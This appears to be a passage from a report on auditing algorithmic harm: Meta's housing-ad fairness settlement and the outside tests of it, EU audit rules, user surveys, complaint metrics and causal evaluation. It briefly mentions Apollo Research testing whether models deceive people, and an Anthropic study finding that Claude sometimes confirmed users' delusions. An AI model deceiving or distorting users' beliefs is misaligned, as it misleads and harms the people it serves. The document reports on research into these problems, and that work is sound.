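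The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. If the software predicts that women are less likely than men to click on the landlord's advert, it will lose more of the auctions to be shown to women, even though the landlord wanted to reach both.

The US housing department filed a complaint about Facebook's housing adverts in 2018, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta. The Justice Department alleged that Meta had let advertisers choose audiences by race, sex, religion and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. It also alleged that Meta's algorithms used some of these characteristics to decide who saw a housing advert. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and stopped offering housing advertisers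 a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build a system to reduce differences in sex and race between the people an advertiser targets and the people who see the advert.

The result was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which repeatedly measures who has seen a housing advert and adjusts the advertiser's bids. Suppose the landlord bids $5 for a click, Meta estimates a 2% chance that a particular woman will click, and the quality score is worth $0.02. The total value is 5 × 0.02 + 0.02, or $0.12, so a rival advert worth $0.13 wins. If VRS raises the bid by 20%, the total value is $0.14 and the landlord wins. VRS can also lower bids for people in a group that has seen too much of the advert.

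The model that makes these adjustments uses a numerical summary of the user to predict whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the imbalance. It doesn't receive the user's race or sex. Advertisers see neither the bids nor the adjustments.

### How the settlement measures fairness

The settlement counts impressions, meaning the number of times Meta shows an advert. For each group, it compares two shares. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the target audience received in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular advert. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

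variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

For sex, the sum covers men and women. For race, it covers Black, Hispanic, white and other users.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of an advert's impressions and women receive 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. To match the eligible ratios, Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men.

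Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and area. Some of the race estimates are wrong, which can make a racial gap look smaller than it is. Errors in Airbnb's coding of photos can have the same effect.

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on coverage targets, which set the share of housing adverts that must stay within a variance of 5% or 10%. The targets rose in stages during 2023. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, gives results for May to August 2024 in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

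| Variance | Target, adverts with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, adverts with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| At most 5% by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| At most 10% by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| At most 5% by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. The targets concern what the system did in use, so the review is an outcome audit of the system's outputs. It shows who saw the adverts but does not show who rented a home.

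The thresholds are fairly loose. If women and men each make up half of the eligible audience, an advert with 600 impressions for women and 400 for men has a variance of 10% and passes at that level. The targets also do not account for how far failing adverts exceed the threshold, so an advert with a variance of 11% counts the same as one with 50%.

### What the terms allow

Imana and colleagues found three gaps in the settlement's terms. One is that variance is measured by impressions, which count repeat views by the same person. If Meta shows an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares of the impressions. If the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the advert. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach, the number of different people who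 see an advert.

The terms also allow levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-off group less. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an advert reaches 600 men and 400 women, once each. If VRS then lowers the bids for men until the advert reaches 400 of each, variance falls from 0.1 to 0, but 200 fewer men see the advert and no more women do. Reaching 500 men and 500 women would also give a variance of 0, and 100 more women would see the advert. The impact ratios in New York's hiring audits can also be equalised by levelling down.

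An advert with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards the coverage targets as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet the targets by correcting small adverts and leaving the largest alone. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues sampled nearly 33,000 political adverts from Meta's public library, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. At the 10% threshold for race, 19% of adverts may fail. The largest 19% of the sample had 1.03 billion impressions, or 79% of the total, whereas a random 19% had about 250 million. At the 5% threshold, 39% of adverts may fail, and the largest 39% had 90% of the impressions.

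This calculation assumes that housing adverts vary in size as much as political ones. It shows only what the terms permit, and Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta favours small adverts. Guidehouse's results are weak evidence that it doesn't, because adverts with more than 1,000 impressions met each threshold more often than the full set, which includes smaller ones. But adverts with 1,500 impressions and 1.5 million impressions both count as having more than 1,000, so the very largest could still meet the thresholds less often. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for adverts of different sizes.

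The baseline also builds any past imbalance in delivery into the target. Suppose an advertiser targets 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and in the past month Meta showed each man 60 adverts and each woman 40. The eligible ratio is 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, so an advert with 60% of its impressions going to men has a variance of zero. The baseline is practical because people who rarely open Facebook can't see many adverts. But in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that fairness goals should not depend on earlier delivery. The guide draws on the Imana study, and two of that study's researchers gave her feedback, so it is not independent confirmation.

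Ebadolahi also points out that VRS ignores disability, national origin and combinations of characteristics. For example, Meta could show an advert 500 times to white women and 500 times to Black men. If the audience is half women and half Black, both variances are zero, although no Black woman has seen the advert.

### Running the same advert twice

Coverage figures measure how balanced housing adverts are with VRS, but not how balanced they would have been without it. To estimate that, Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical adverts and used VRS on only one advert in each pair.

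They could do this without Meta's help because VRS applies to adverts that the buyer labels as housing, employment or credit. They labelled one copy of each advert as housing and left the other unlabelled. Meta requires the label on real housing adverts, so the researchers advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. They expected the hair advert to go mostly to Black women and the golf advert mostly to white men, which would give VRS a skew to correct.

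The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list people's race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers sent the two copies of an advert to separate audiences so that the copies would not bid against each other.

Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advert, but it does report their area. For the tests of race, the researchers included only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from the others, so they could tell from the area which group had seen the advert.

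Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The six adverts were each tested for both race and sex with three sets of audiences, which made 36 pairs.

VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests of race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 tests.

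VRS also reduced the adverts' reach by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by an average of 12.0%. These are largely the same effect, since the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches 9.8% fewer people, reaching each one costs about 11% more.

For the hair advert, Imana and colleagues also counted how many people the advert reached in each group. In four of the six pairs, VRS reduced the number reached in both groups. In another, one group lost many viewers without a corresponding gain for the other. This is direct evidence that VRS can level down, but it comes from a single advert that did not offer housing, a job or credit, so it does not show how often VRS levels down for housing adverts.

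Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit adverts, which the housing targets did not cover. Imana and colleagues ran the hair advert with each label on three audiences. With the housing label, 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black, close to their share of the available audience. The figure was 55–60% with the employment or credit label and 60–65% with no label. In this test, most of the correction appeared only with the housing label, for which Meta had a legal target.

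### A cheaper way to balance an advert

Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method to see whether fairness required the extra cost. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, each aimed at one combination of race and sex, and compared the total result with a single $20 campaign that used VRS. Across another 36 comparisons, splitting the budget generally reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men, at a lower cost per person.

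That is good evidence that VRS is not the cheapest way to achieve balance. It doesn't show whether splitting the budget raises costs, because every campaign in the experiment used one of the two methods. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal reach, since some groups cost more to advertise to than others.

Most advertisers could not use this method themselves. They rarely know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers options that target people by protected characteristics. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could divide the budgets internally, using the race estimates it already makes for VRS. That might raise a legal question, because part of the government's case was that Meta classified users by protected characteristics.

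### How far to trust the paired tests

Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible ratios, because only Meta knows how many adverts each user saw in the previous month. They used the average delivery ratios of their own VRS adverts, which assumes that VRS works. If the true eligible ratio for Black users were 0.5 and VRS always delivered 0.42, the real variance would be 0.08, but this method would show almost none.

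A separate check makes such a large error unlikely. Meta could match only some of the voters to accounts, and about 43% of those it matched were Black, close to the 42% average for the VRS adverts. This comparison is inexact too, because the eligible ratio also depends on how many adverts each person has seen.

The two copies of an advert went to different people, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Repeating each test on three random audiences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Areas can also differ in ways unrelated to race. Earlier studies checked for this by swapping the areas used for Black and white voters. Imana and colleagues skipped that step because it would have doubled their costs and an earlier study had found similar results after swapping.

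The researchers also relied on the housing label to switch VRS on, having inferred from public statements that it does so. Meta could in principle treat labelled adverts differently in some other way. The test covered only small, one-day campaigns. VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so longer campaigns might become more balanced. Tests with $20 adverts also cannot show how Meta treats an advertiser that spends millions.

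The sources on these tests include no published reply from Meta, but several Meta staff co-wrote a paper on a related problem. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examines 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared different versions of a campaign. The versions often reached different kinds of people because Meta's algorithms optimised the audience for each. A version may therefore appear to work better only because a more receptive audience saw it.

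This problem affects the VRS tests less, because each pair contained the same advert and the researchers were measuring who saw it, not how people responded. When advertisers kept all the settings identical, Burtch and colleagues found no sign of different audiences, but only three tests in their main sample met that condition. For future tests, they recommend specifying where an advert appears, such as the Facebook news feed, instead of letting Meta choose between Facebook and Instagram.

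Outside tests can also have legal consequences. In an October 2026 interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*), the Dutch lawyer Berty Bannor says that the campaign group Global Witness paid to run real job adverts on Facebook, with neutral wording and pictures, and found that Meta showed them selectively by sex. Bannor says that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since ruled that Meta's delivery of job adverts discriminates by sex.

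### What the official reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the settlement's independent reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. For each housing advert with at least 300 impressions, Meta gives Guidehouse a coded identifier, the advert's dates, its impressions by sex and estimated race, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse then recalculates the variance and coverage. In its 2024 report, every coverage figure matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point.

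A match shows that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but not that it counted the impressions correctly. To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created records of 10 million imaginary users and 10,000 imaginary adverts, and had Meta run its sampling and race estimation on them. It also tried counting every real advert with seriously incomplete or inconsistent data as a failure, and Meta still met all the targets. These are useful checks on the method, but a test on imaginary users can't show whether Meta's data on real users is accurate.

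Meta also adds random noise to the data to protect users' privacy. Imana and colleagues criticise Meta's public documents for not stating how much noise it adds, and note that Meta could attribute any discrepancy an outsider finds to the noise. According to Guidehouse, the noise settings are in Meta's agreement with the government.

The settlement required Meta to give the reviewer any information necessary to verify compliance, and let the court resolve disputes over what to disclose. Guidehouse saw limited information mainly because its task was narrow. It could calculate variance without knowing how many people saw an advert or what the advertiser paid.

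The public record ends well before the settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's page on the case, which lists five reviewer reports, and its page of compliance news, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), were both last updated in January 2025. Meta owed a compliance report every four months, so there should be five more covering September 2024 to April 2026. The two pages do not show whether those reports exist, whether the parties extended the settlement or whether Meta still uses VRS. If Meta still accepts the same labels, researchers could repeat the paired tests to check whether the system still works.

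### What an outside auditor needs

Guidehouse had data on every eligible housing advert but no comparison without VRS. Imana and colleagues made that comparison, but only for adverts they bought themselves. An auditor testing whether VRS helps people would need the full data and the comparison, along with the number of people reached in each group and the cost to advertisers. To learn whether more people found a home, the auditor would also need information from landlords or tenants.

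Meta's existing "Lift" tests could help with the comparison. In these tests, Meta randomly divides users into those who can see an advert and those who can't. Burtch and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the groups in 3,204 such tests. An auditor could ask Meta to assign users at random to VRS or to another fairness method, such as dividing the budget. This would avoid running real housing adverts with no protection.

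The auditor also needs freedom to choose the questions and publish the answers. Arrangements elsewhere offer different combinations of access and independence.

The European Union's Digital Services Act creates two routes for examining very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first is Article 37, which requires a yearly independent audit of how well a platform meets its obligations, including its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as Meta did with Guidehouse, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year or audited it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor can request all the relevant data and enter the platform's premises. The platform must later publish the report but can remove confidential information.

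Article 40 comes closer to providing the access that Imana and colleagues lacked, because it lets researchers apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. The rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. Examples in the rules include data on how platforms target adverts, what advertisers pay and the results of internal experiments. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously threaten security or trade secrets.

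Research under Article 40 can cover effects on people, because it must concern risks such as discrimination or harm to health, or the measures that platforms take against them. But the risks must be in the EU, so a study of American housing adverts alone would not qualify. The right to data also depends on enforcement. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain even public data.

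Two AI developers have recently given outsiders much closer access, though no law required it. Anthropic announced in October that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

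OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| Who examines the company | What they may see | What they may publish | Whether effects on people are in scope |
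|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who buy adverts | The same reports as any advertiser | Their own results, without the company's approval | Who sees adverts and at what cost |
| Guidehouse | Meta's impression counts for housing adverts | Reports that the Justice Department posts online | Only the balance of impressions by sex and race |
| Auditors under the EU Act | Relevant data and premises | A report that the platform releases, with confidential parts removed | Indirectly, through the platform's duty to reduce risks |
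| Approved researchers under the EU Act | Internal data needed for their project | Results, which they must make public | Yes, for risks in the EU |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Reports, subject to narrow redactions | Mainly risks from the models themselves |
| Four groups at OpenAI | Whatever their agreed scope covers | Reports, subject to redactions and requests for delay | Mainly risks from the models themselves |

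The last two entries reflect the kind of work these groups do. METR is known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive people. Their tests could reveal a dangerous fault before a model reaches the public. But an employer that uses the model to screen applicants owns the records of who got an interview, and even an evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic or OpenAI may never see them.

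## Asking the people affected

An auditor who can see all a company's records will still miss harm the company never recorded. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who has since testified against Meta, gave an example in a 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, which he released in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023). His 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars on Instagram, and someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her deeply but was far from breaking Instagram's rules. She could delete it or block the person who wrote it, but that person could then leave similar comments for someone else.

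Béjar ran Facebook's user-protection teams until 2015. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told the US Senate that well over 90% of the problems people reported in those years did not technically break the company's rules. In half of the incidents that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders.

### How a tiny prevalence can affect many people

Meta's main public measure of harmful content is prevalence, the share of content views that are views of posts that break its rules. In 2021 a Meta executive put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05%, or one view in 2,000, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

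That figure sounds negligible, but people look at a lot of posts. Suppose each user views 1,000 a week and the hate speech is spread at random. The chance that a user sees none is 0.9995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 61%:

share of users who see at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%

Real hate speech is not spread randomly across users. This example has one hateful view for every two users each week. If the same 5% of users received all of those views, they would each see ten and everyone else would see none. Prevalence would still be 0.05%, so it can't show how many people are affected or how badly.

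In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

Both of OpenAI's rates still depend on the company's own definitions and on software that applies them. A survey lets people judge for themselves whether something bad happened.

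### Meta's survey of bad experiences

Béjar returned to the company as a consultant in 2019 and worked with Instagram's well-being team, which developed the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). In June and July 2021, Instagram surveyed almost 240,000 users about 22 problems. Slides from Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, describe the method. The survey went to a random sample of users and asked each person about five of the problems, also chosen at random. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that this had happened in the past week, only before then, or never.

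In the previous week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five problems. The share was 54.1% at ages 13 to 15, 57.3% at 16 to 17 and 31.2% at 45 and over. The rates for individual problems are more useful than these totals, because the 22 problems include seeing too many adverts and the app crashing.

| Experience in the previous seven days | All users | Ages 13–15 |
|---|---|---|
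| Saw discrimination against someone | 25.3% | 26% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 19.2% | About 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 11.9% | About 13% |

Béjar first gave Zuckerberg much higher figures for the youngest group, including 24.4% for unwanted sexual advances. Company researchers had calculated these percentages only among teenagers who reported at least one bad experience. Multiplying 24.4% by the 54.1% who had reported one gives 13.2%, close to the corrected figure of 13%.

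After the correction, the youngest users were only slightly worse off than users in general on these three measures. The difference between girls and boys was larger. At ages 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts.

Béjar's argument rests on how rarely users reported bad experiences to the company. He told Zuckerberg that 51% of users had a bad experience in a week, that 1% of those reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the content removed. Out of 10,000 users, about 5,100 had a bad experience, 51 reported it and one got the content removed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since removing a post can't fix some bad experiences, such as a crash, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

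Béjar also argues that Meta works on what it measures, so managers judged on prevalence have little reason to deal with anything else. He wants regulators to make platforms publish, every quarter, the share of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances. The survey could also suggest remedies. Of the people who had received such advances, 68.6% said they came in private messages and 93.8% said they did not know the sender. Instagram could therefore limit messages from strangers without judging what any message says.

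### Meta's objections to self-reports

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that a survey is not a review of the posts themselves, according to Shepparton News. He was talking about another BEEF result, that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen nudity they did not want to see. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a legal deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" (Claims Journal, 2026).

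The BEEF question did not define an unwanted sexual advance, so a "yes" could refer to a clumsy compliment or a demand for nude photographs. People also forget incidents or misremember when they happened. Only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey, and because age was the last question, the results by age leave out everyone who stopped early.

But Meta's own researchers treated such surveys as useful evidence. An internal page in Béjar's documents describes an older survey called TRIPS, which asked Facebook and Instagram users about similar problems. According to the page, people's perceptions let the company check whether changes to its products work. The researchers also knew about some of the weaknesses, and included the answer "more than 7 days ago" because people might otherwise count older incidents as recent.

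*His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that managers who had built their careers on reducing prevalence resisted the new approach. Stone denied there was a conflict and said Meta acts on both kinds of measure.

In 2021 Facebook added notes to some of its earlier research on teenagers, saying that the research was designed to understand perceptions, not to measure prevalence or establish causes. BEEF did estimate how common each problem was, using a random sample. But it can't show whether Instagram lowers teenagers' self-esteem, because some of them might have compared themselves with others anyway. Instagram's role is easier to establish when someone received a sexual message through it.

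The survey also let Instagram test its safety work. The company had withheld the product changes the team made in the first half of 2021 from some users, called a holdout group, and it surveyed them too. Users who had the changes reported less exposure to disturbing violence and less trouble posting, but more worry about privacy. The slides report no significant differences for the other problems, which were most of those compared, although the team had chosen a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point.

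### Surveys that companies do not control

Mosseri said in his deposition that Meta does not generally share survey results. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California runs a public alternative, the *Social Media Index* (2023), which began with a representative sample of 1,965 US adults. The centre has kept surveying the panel since. It asks users of each service whether, in the past 28 days, they had an experience there that affected them negatively or saw content they considered bad for the world. It also asks about meaningful connections with people and about learning something useful.

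The newest published results for adults come from the sixth round, which ended in January 2025. Motyl reports in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* that 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users had seen content they considered bad for the world, the two highest rates among 16 services. This rate had not changed significantly for any service since 2023. Only the neighbourhood network Nextdoor had significantly improved on negative personal experiences.

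The Neely Center asks the same questions about every service, so readers can compare companies, which they can't do with prevalence figures based on each company's own rules. But it has no access to the companies' records, so it can't link an answer to a particular post or product change. Rates can also shift because people leave. If the unhappiest users leave first, a service can appear to improve without changing anything, and X lost more than a quarter of its monthly US adult users during the surveys.

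*Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted between February and December 2025. The research group includes people who have worked on the Neely surveys. In the previous four weeks, 13.5% of the teenagers had seen unwanted sexual images online and 2.0% had offline. Among TikTok users, 42.8% said the app had disrupted their sleep, and 28.3% of Instagram users said the same of Instagram.

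An estimate near 30% from only 482 people has a margin of error of at least four percentage points. Meta's survey was about 500 times as large and could detect much smaller changes, but the public saw its results only because of a whistleblower and a lawsuit.

### Observing AI products in use

Chatbots are harder to study this way, because each conversation is private and different. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that tests AI applications at three levels. Evaluators check whether the application does what it should, red teams try to make it fail, and ordinary people use it in field tests and answer questions about the experience. The pilot used three simple tasks: discussing television without spoilers, planning meals and giving travel advice.

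Field testing can uncover problems that a fixed list of test questions would miss, such as a user trusting a confident but wrong answer. But ARIA's testers carried out set tasks with little at stake. The results show how people respond to an application during a test, and are only limited evidence of how months of use would affect them.

AI companies have the records to study longer use, and two recent studies show what the companies can and can't learn from them. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content and surveyed more than 4,000 users. In a separate four-week trial, 981 people used versions of ChatGPT that differed in voice and suggested conversation topics.

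Emotional conversations were rare and concentrated among a small number of users. In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonely, because participants largely chose how long to use it, and lonely people may want to talk to it more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare using one with not using one. MIT researchers led the trial, but OpenAI held the wider usage records, which outsiders can't reanalyse.

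In the second study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic and academic researchers used software to screen about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. They looked for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. The most common severe form, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Anthropic controlled the data. The researchers measured only the potential for harm, because they could see the conversations but not what users did next.

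Users rated the potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others. This is a serious problem for any measure based on satisfaction, because people may enjoy something that harms them. Other people may be unable to notice the harm. The hiring company's faulty update rejected 3,000 applicants, who never saw their scores, so a survey of applicants would probably not have found the fault.

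Surveys also have to reach people with the relevant experience. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 29% of US adults said that using chatbots for stress does more to hurt people, and 22% said it does more to help. Another Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that only about one in ten uses chatbots for emotional support. The first result is therefore mostly public opinion about other people's experiences, so it is closer to a reputational metric than to a measure of outcomes.

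### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints cost less than surveys and arrive continuously, but their number depends on two things:

complaints = people harmed × share of them who complain

Suppose the hiring company's tools wrongly reject 2,000 people in a year and 1% of them complain (20 complaints). The company then starts telling applicants why the software rejected them and how to appeal. The following year, the tools wrongly reject 1,500 people and 6% complain (90 complaints). Complaints have more than quadrupled, although wrongful rejections have fallen by a quarter. A target for reducing complaints would therefore give managers a reason to make complaining harder.

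Facebook found that the design of a reporting form affects how many people complete it. Before 2015 it worked with psychologists at Yale University to improve how 13- and 14-year-olds reported bullying. According to Béjar, 11% of them completed the process at the start and 82% did by the end, even though it had become longer. Slides from the project show a much smaller effect in late 2012, when Facebook randomly gave young users either the old version or a new one. Of those given the old version, 77% completed it, compared with 80% for the new one. The two comparisons cover different periods and versions, so the rise from 11% to 82% shouldn't be credited to any single redesign.

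To interpret a rise in complaints, a company needs a separate estimate of how many people were harmed, which it can get from a repeated survey. If reports of bullying double while the survey estimates stay steady, more of the people affected are probably reporting it. If the survey estimates double too, bullying has probably increased.

Counts from public incident databases, like Microsoft's case counts, can reflect more reporting as well as more harm. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies mainly on news stories about harm involving AI. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents from it for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The database is useful for learning how AI systems fail, but it doesn't reliably measure how often they fail.

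### What the UN principles ask for

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, treat the views of affected people as a normal part of measurement. Principle 20 says companies should track how effective their response to harm is, using both qualitative and quantitative indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company, including from affected people. The official commentary calls for particular effort in this tracking where those people belong to vulnerable or marginalised groups.

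Complaint channels can provide some of that feedback. Principle 31's criteria for an effective channel include that people trust it, know about it and can use it, and that the company learns from complaints. Under Principle 21, companies should also publish enough information for outsiders to judge whether their response was adequate.

Under the principles, as under the OECD's guidance, counting completed reviews isn't enough. The hiring company would need to track something like interview rates by age and ask older applicants about their experience. But the principles aren't legally binding, don't name particular indicators and don't require proof that a programme caused an improvement. A company could ask for feedback, choose which parts of it to count and still say that it follows the principles.

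### Who should choose the indicators

Some critics want affected people to choose what a company measures. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* argues that somebody has to define an "impact" in a way that can be measured, and that the definition may leave out the harm that matters. For example, a hiring algorithm's unequal error rates are an impact, but the harm is that someone unfairly loses a job.

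*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a US healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted cost well, so an audit of its accuracy could have approved it. Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it.

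The case is strong evidence that the choice of measure can harm people, but weaker evidence that communities would have chosen better, because researchers with access to patient records, not communities, found the fault.

Facebook's work with Yale shows how a company can consult people and still keep the important decision for itself. The team held eight focus groups with a total of 50 pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils disliked the word "report" because it suggested trouble and authority, so Facebook changed the wording to "This post is a problem". The pupils also helped the team distinguish different kinds of bullying.

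The adults decided what counted as success. They considered blocking people "likely an ineffective coping strategy" and wanted teenagers to message the person responsible or a trusted adult instead. In an early comparison of more serious cases, 43% of those using the new version contacted a trusted adult, compared with 19% using the old one, and blocking fell from 44% to 28%. The adults counted both changes as progress, but a teenager who wanted no more contact with the bully might have disagreed about the drop in blocking. In the 2021 survey, blocking or muting an account was Instagram users' most common response to a bad experience.

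Handing over the choice raises other problems, including who speaks for a community. Volunteers are often the people with the most time or the strongest views, and a large sample doesn't solve this. UCLA's *Adolescents’ Encounters with Hate on Social Media* (2026) found that 79% of more than 28,000 pupils had seen hate speech on social media in the previous month. All attended schools that held assemblies on social media safety, and such schools may already have had more trouble. In Lee and colleagues' much smaller but representative sample, 48.6% of those aged 15 to 17 had witnessed discrimination, online or offline. The questions differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the choice of schools.

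Participating also takes time, usually unpaid, and can mean describing painful events to the company that allowed them. A group that several companies consult every year may reasonably refuse.

Different communities will also choose different measures, which makes results hard to compare. Small differences in definition already cause confusion. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Shimabukuro (2026) points out that the headline figure for the share of people who do this was 27%, far above Pew's 10% for emotional support, and that the broader definition included using AI for entertainment.

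The Everyday Peace Indicators project, which the political scientists Pamina Firchow and Roger Mac Ginty started in sub-Saharan Africa, shows one way to deal with these problems. Researchers asked people in places affected by conflict how they judged whether their own area was peaceful. Separate groups of men, women and young people suggested signs, and the communities then chose which ones to use in later surveys. Some communities looked at whether dogs barked at night, which could mean that strangers were about. Others looked at whether it was safe to go outside to the toilet after dark.

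An outside expert would probably not have thought of either sign, and neither would make sense everywhere. In *Measuring Peace* (2017), Firchow and Mac Ginty argue that local indicators can complement standard ones, and that grouping them under broader themes such as security allows some comparison between places. The hiring company could do something similar by tracking interview rates by age for every employer and letting applicants choose a few further measures, such as how often a rejection comes with a reason they can challenge.

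## Testing whether the programme caused the change

A company may choose its indicators with the people affected, measure them well and see them improve, and still not know whether its programme helped. The programme's causal effect is the actual outcome minus the counterfactual:

effect = outcome with the programme − outcome without it

Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual from other people or other periods. A before-and-after comparison uses the same group's past, which works only if nothing else would have changed:

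change over time = effect of the programme + change that would have happened anyway

Airbnb's published figures have this problem, since booking success rose for white guests too. A before-and-after comparison is especially likely to overstate a programme's effect when the company starts the programme after an unusually bad year. Suppose the hiring company's tools wrongly reject about 2,000 people in a typical year but 2,600 in the year that prompts the programme. If the next year is typical, wrongful rejections fall by 23% even if the programme does nothing.

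### Random assignment

Drawing lots is the most reliable way to create a comparison group. The hiring company could choose at random which 100 of 200 employers receive the corrected tools this year, then compare how often older applicants get interviews in the two groups. With enough employers, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, such as recruiters' attitudes. A labour shortage would raise interview rates in both groups, so it would not explain a difference between them.

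The company must control who gets the change and measure both groups in the same way. It must also keep employers in the groups the draw assigned them to, even if some never install the update. If it dropped those employers, it would be comparing willing employers with a mix of willing and unwilling ones.

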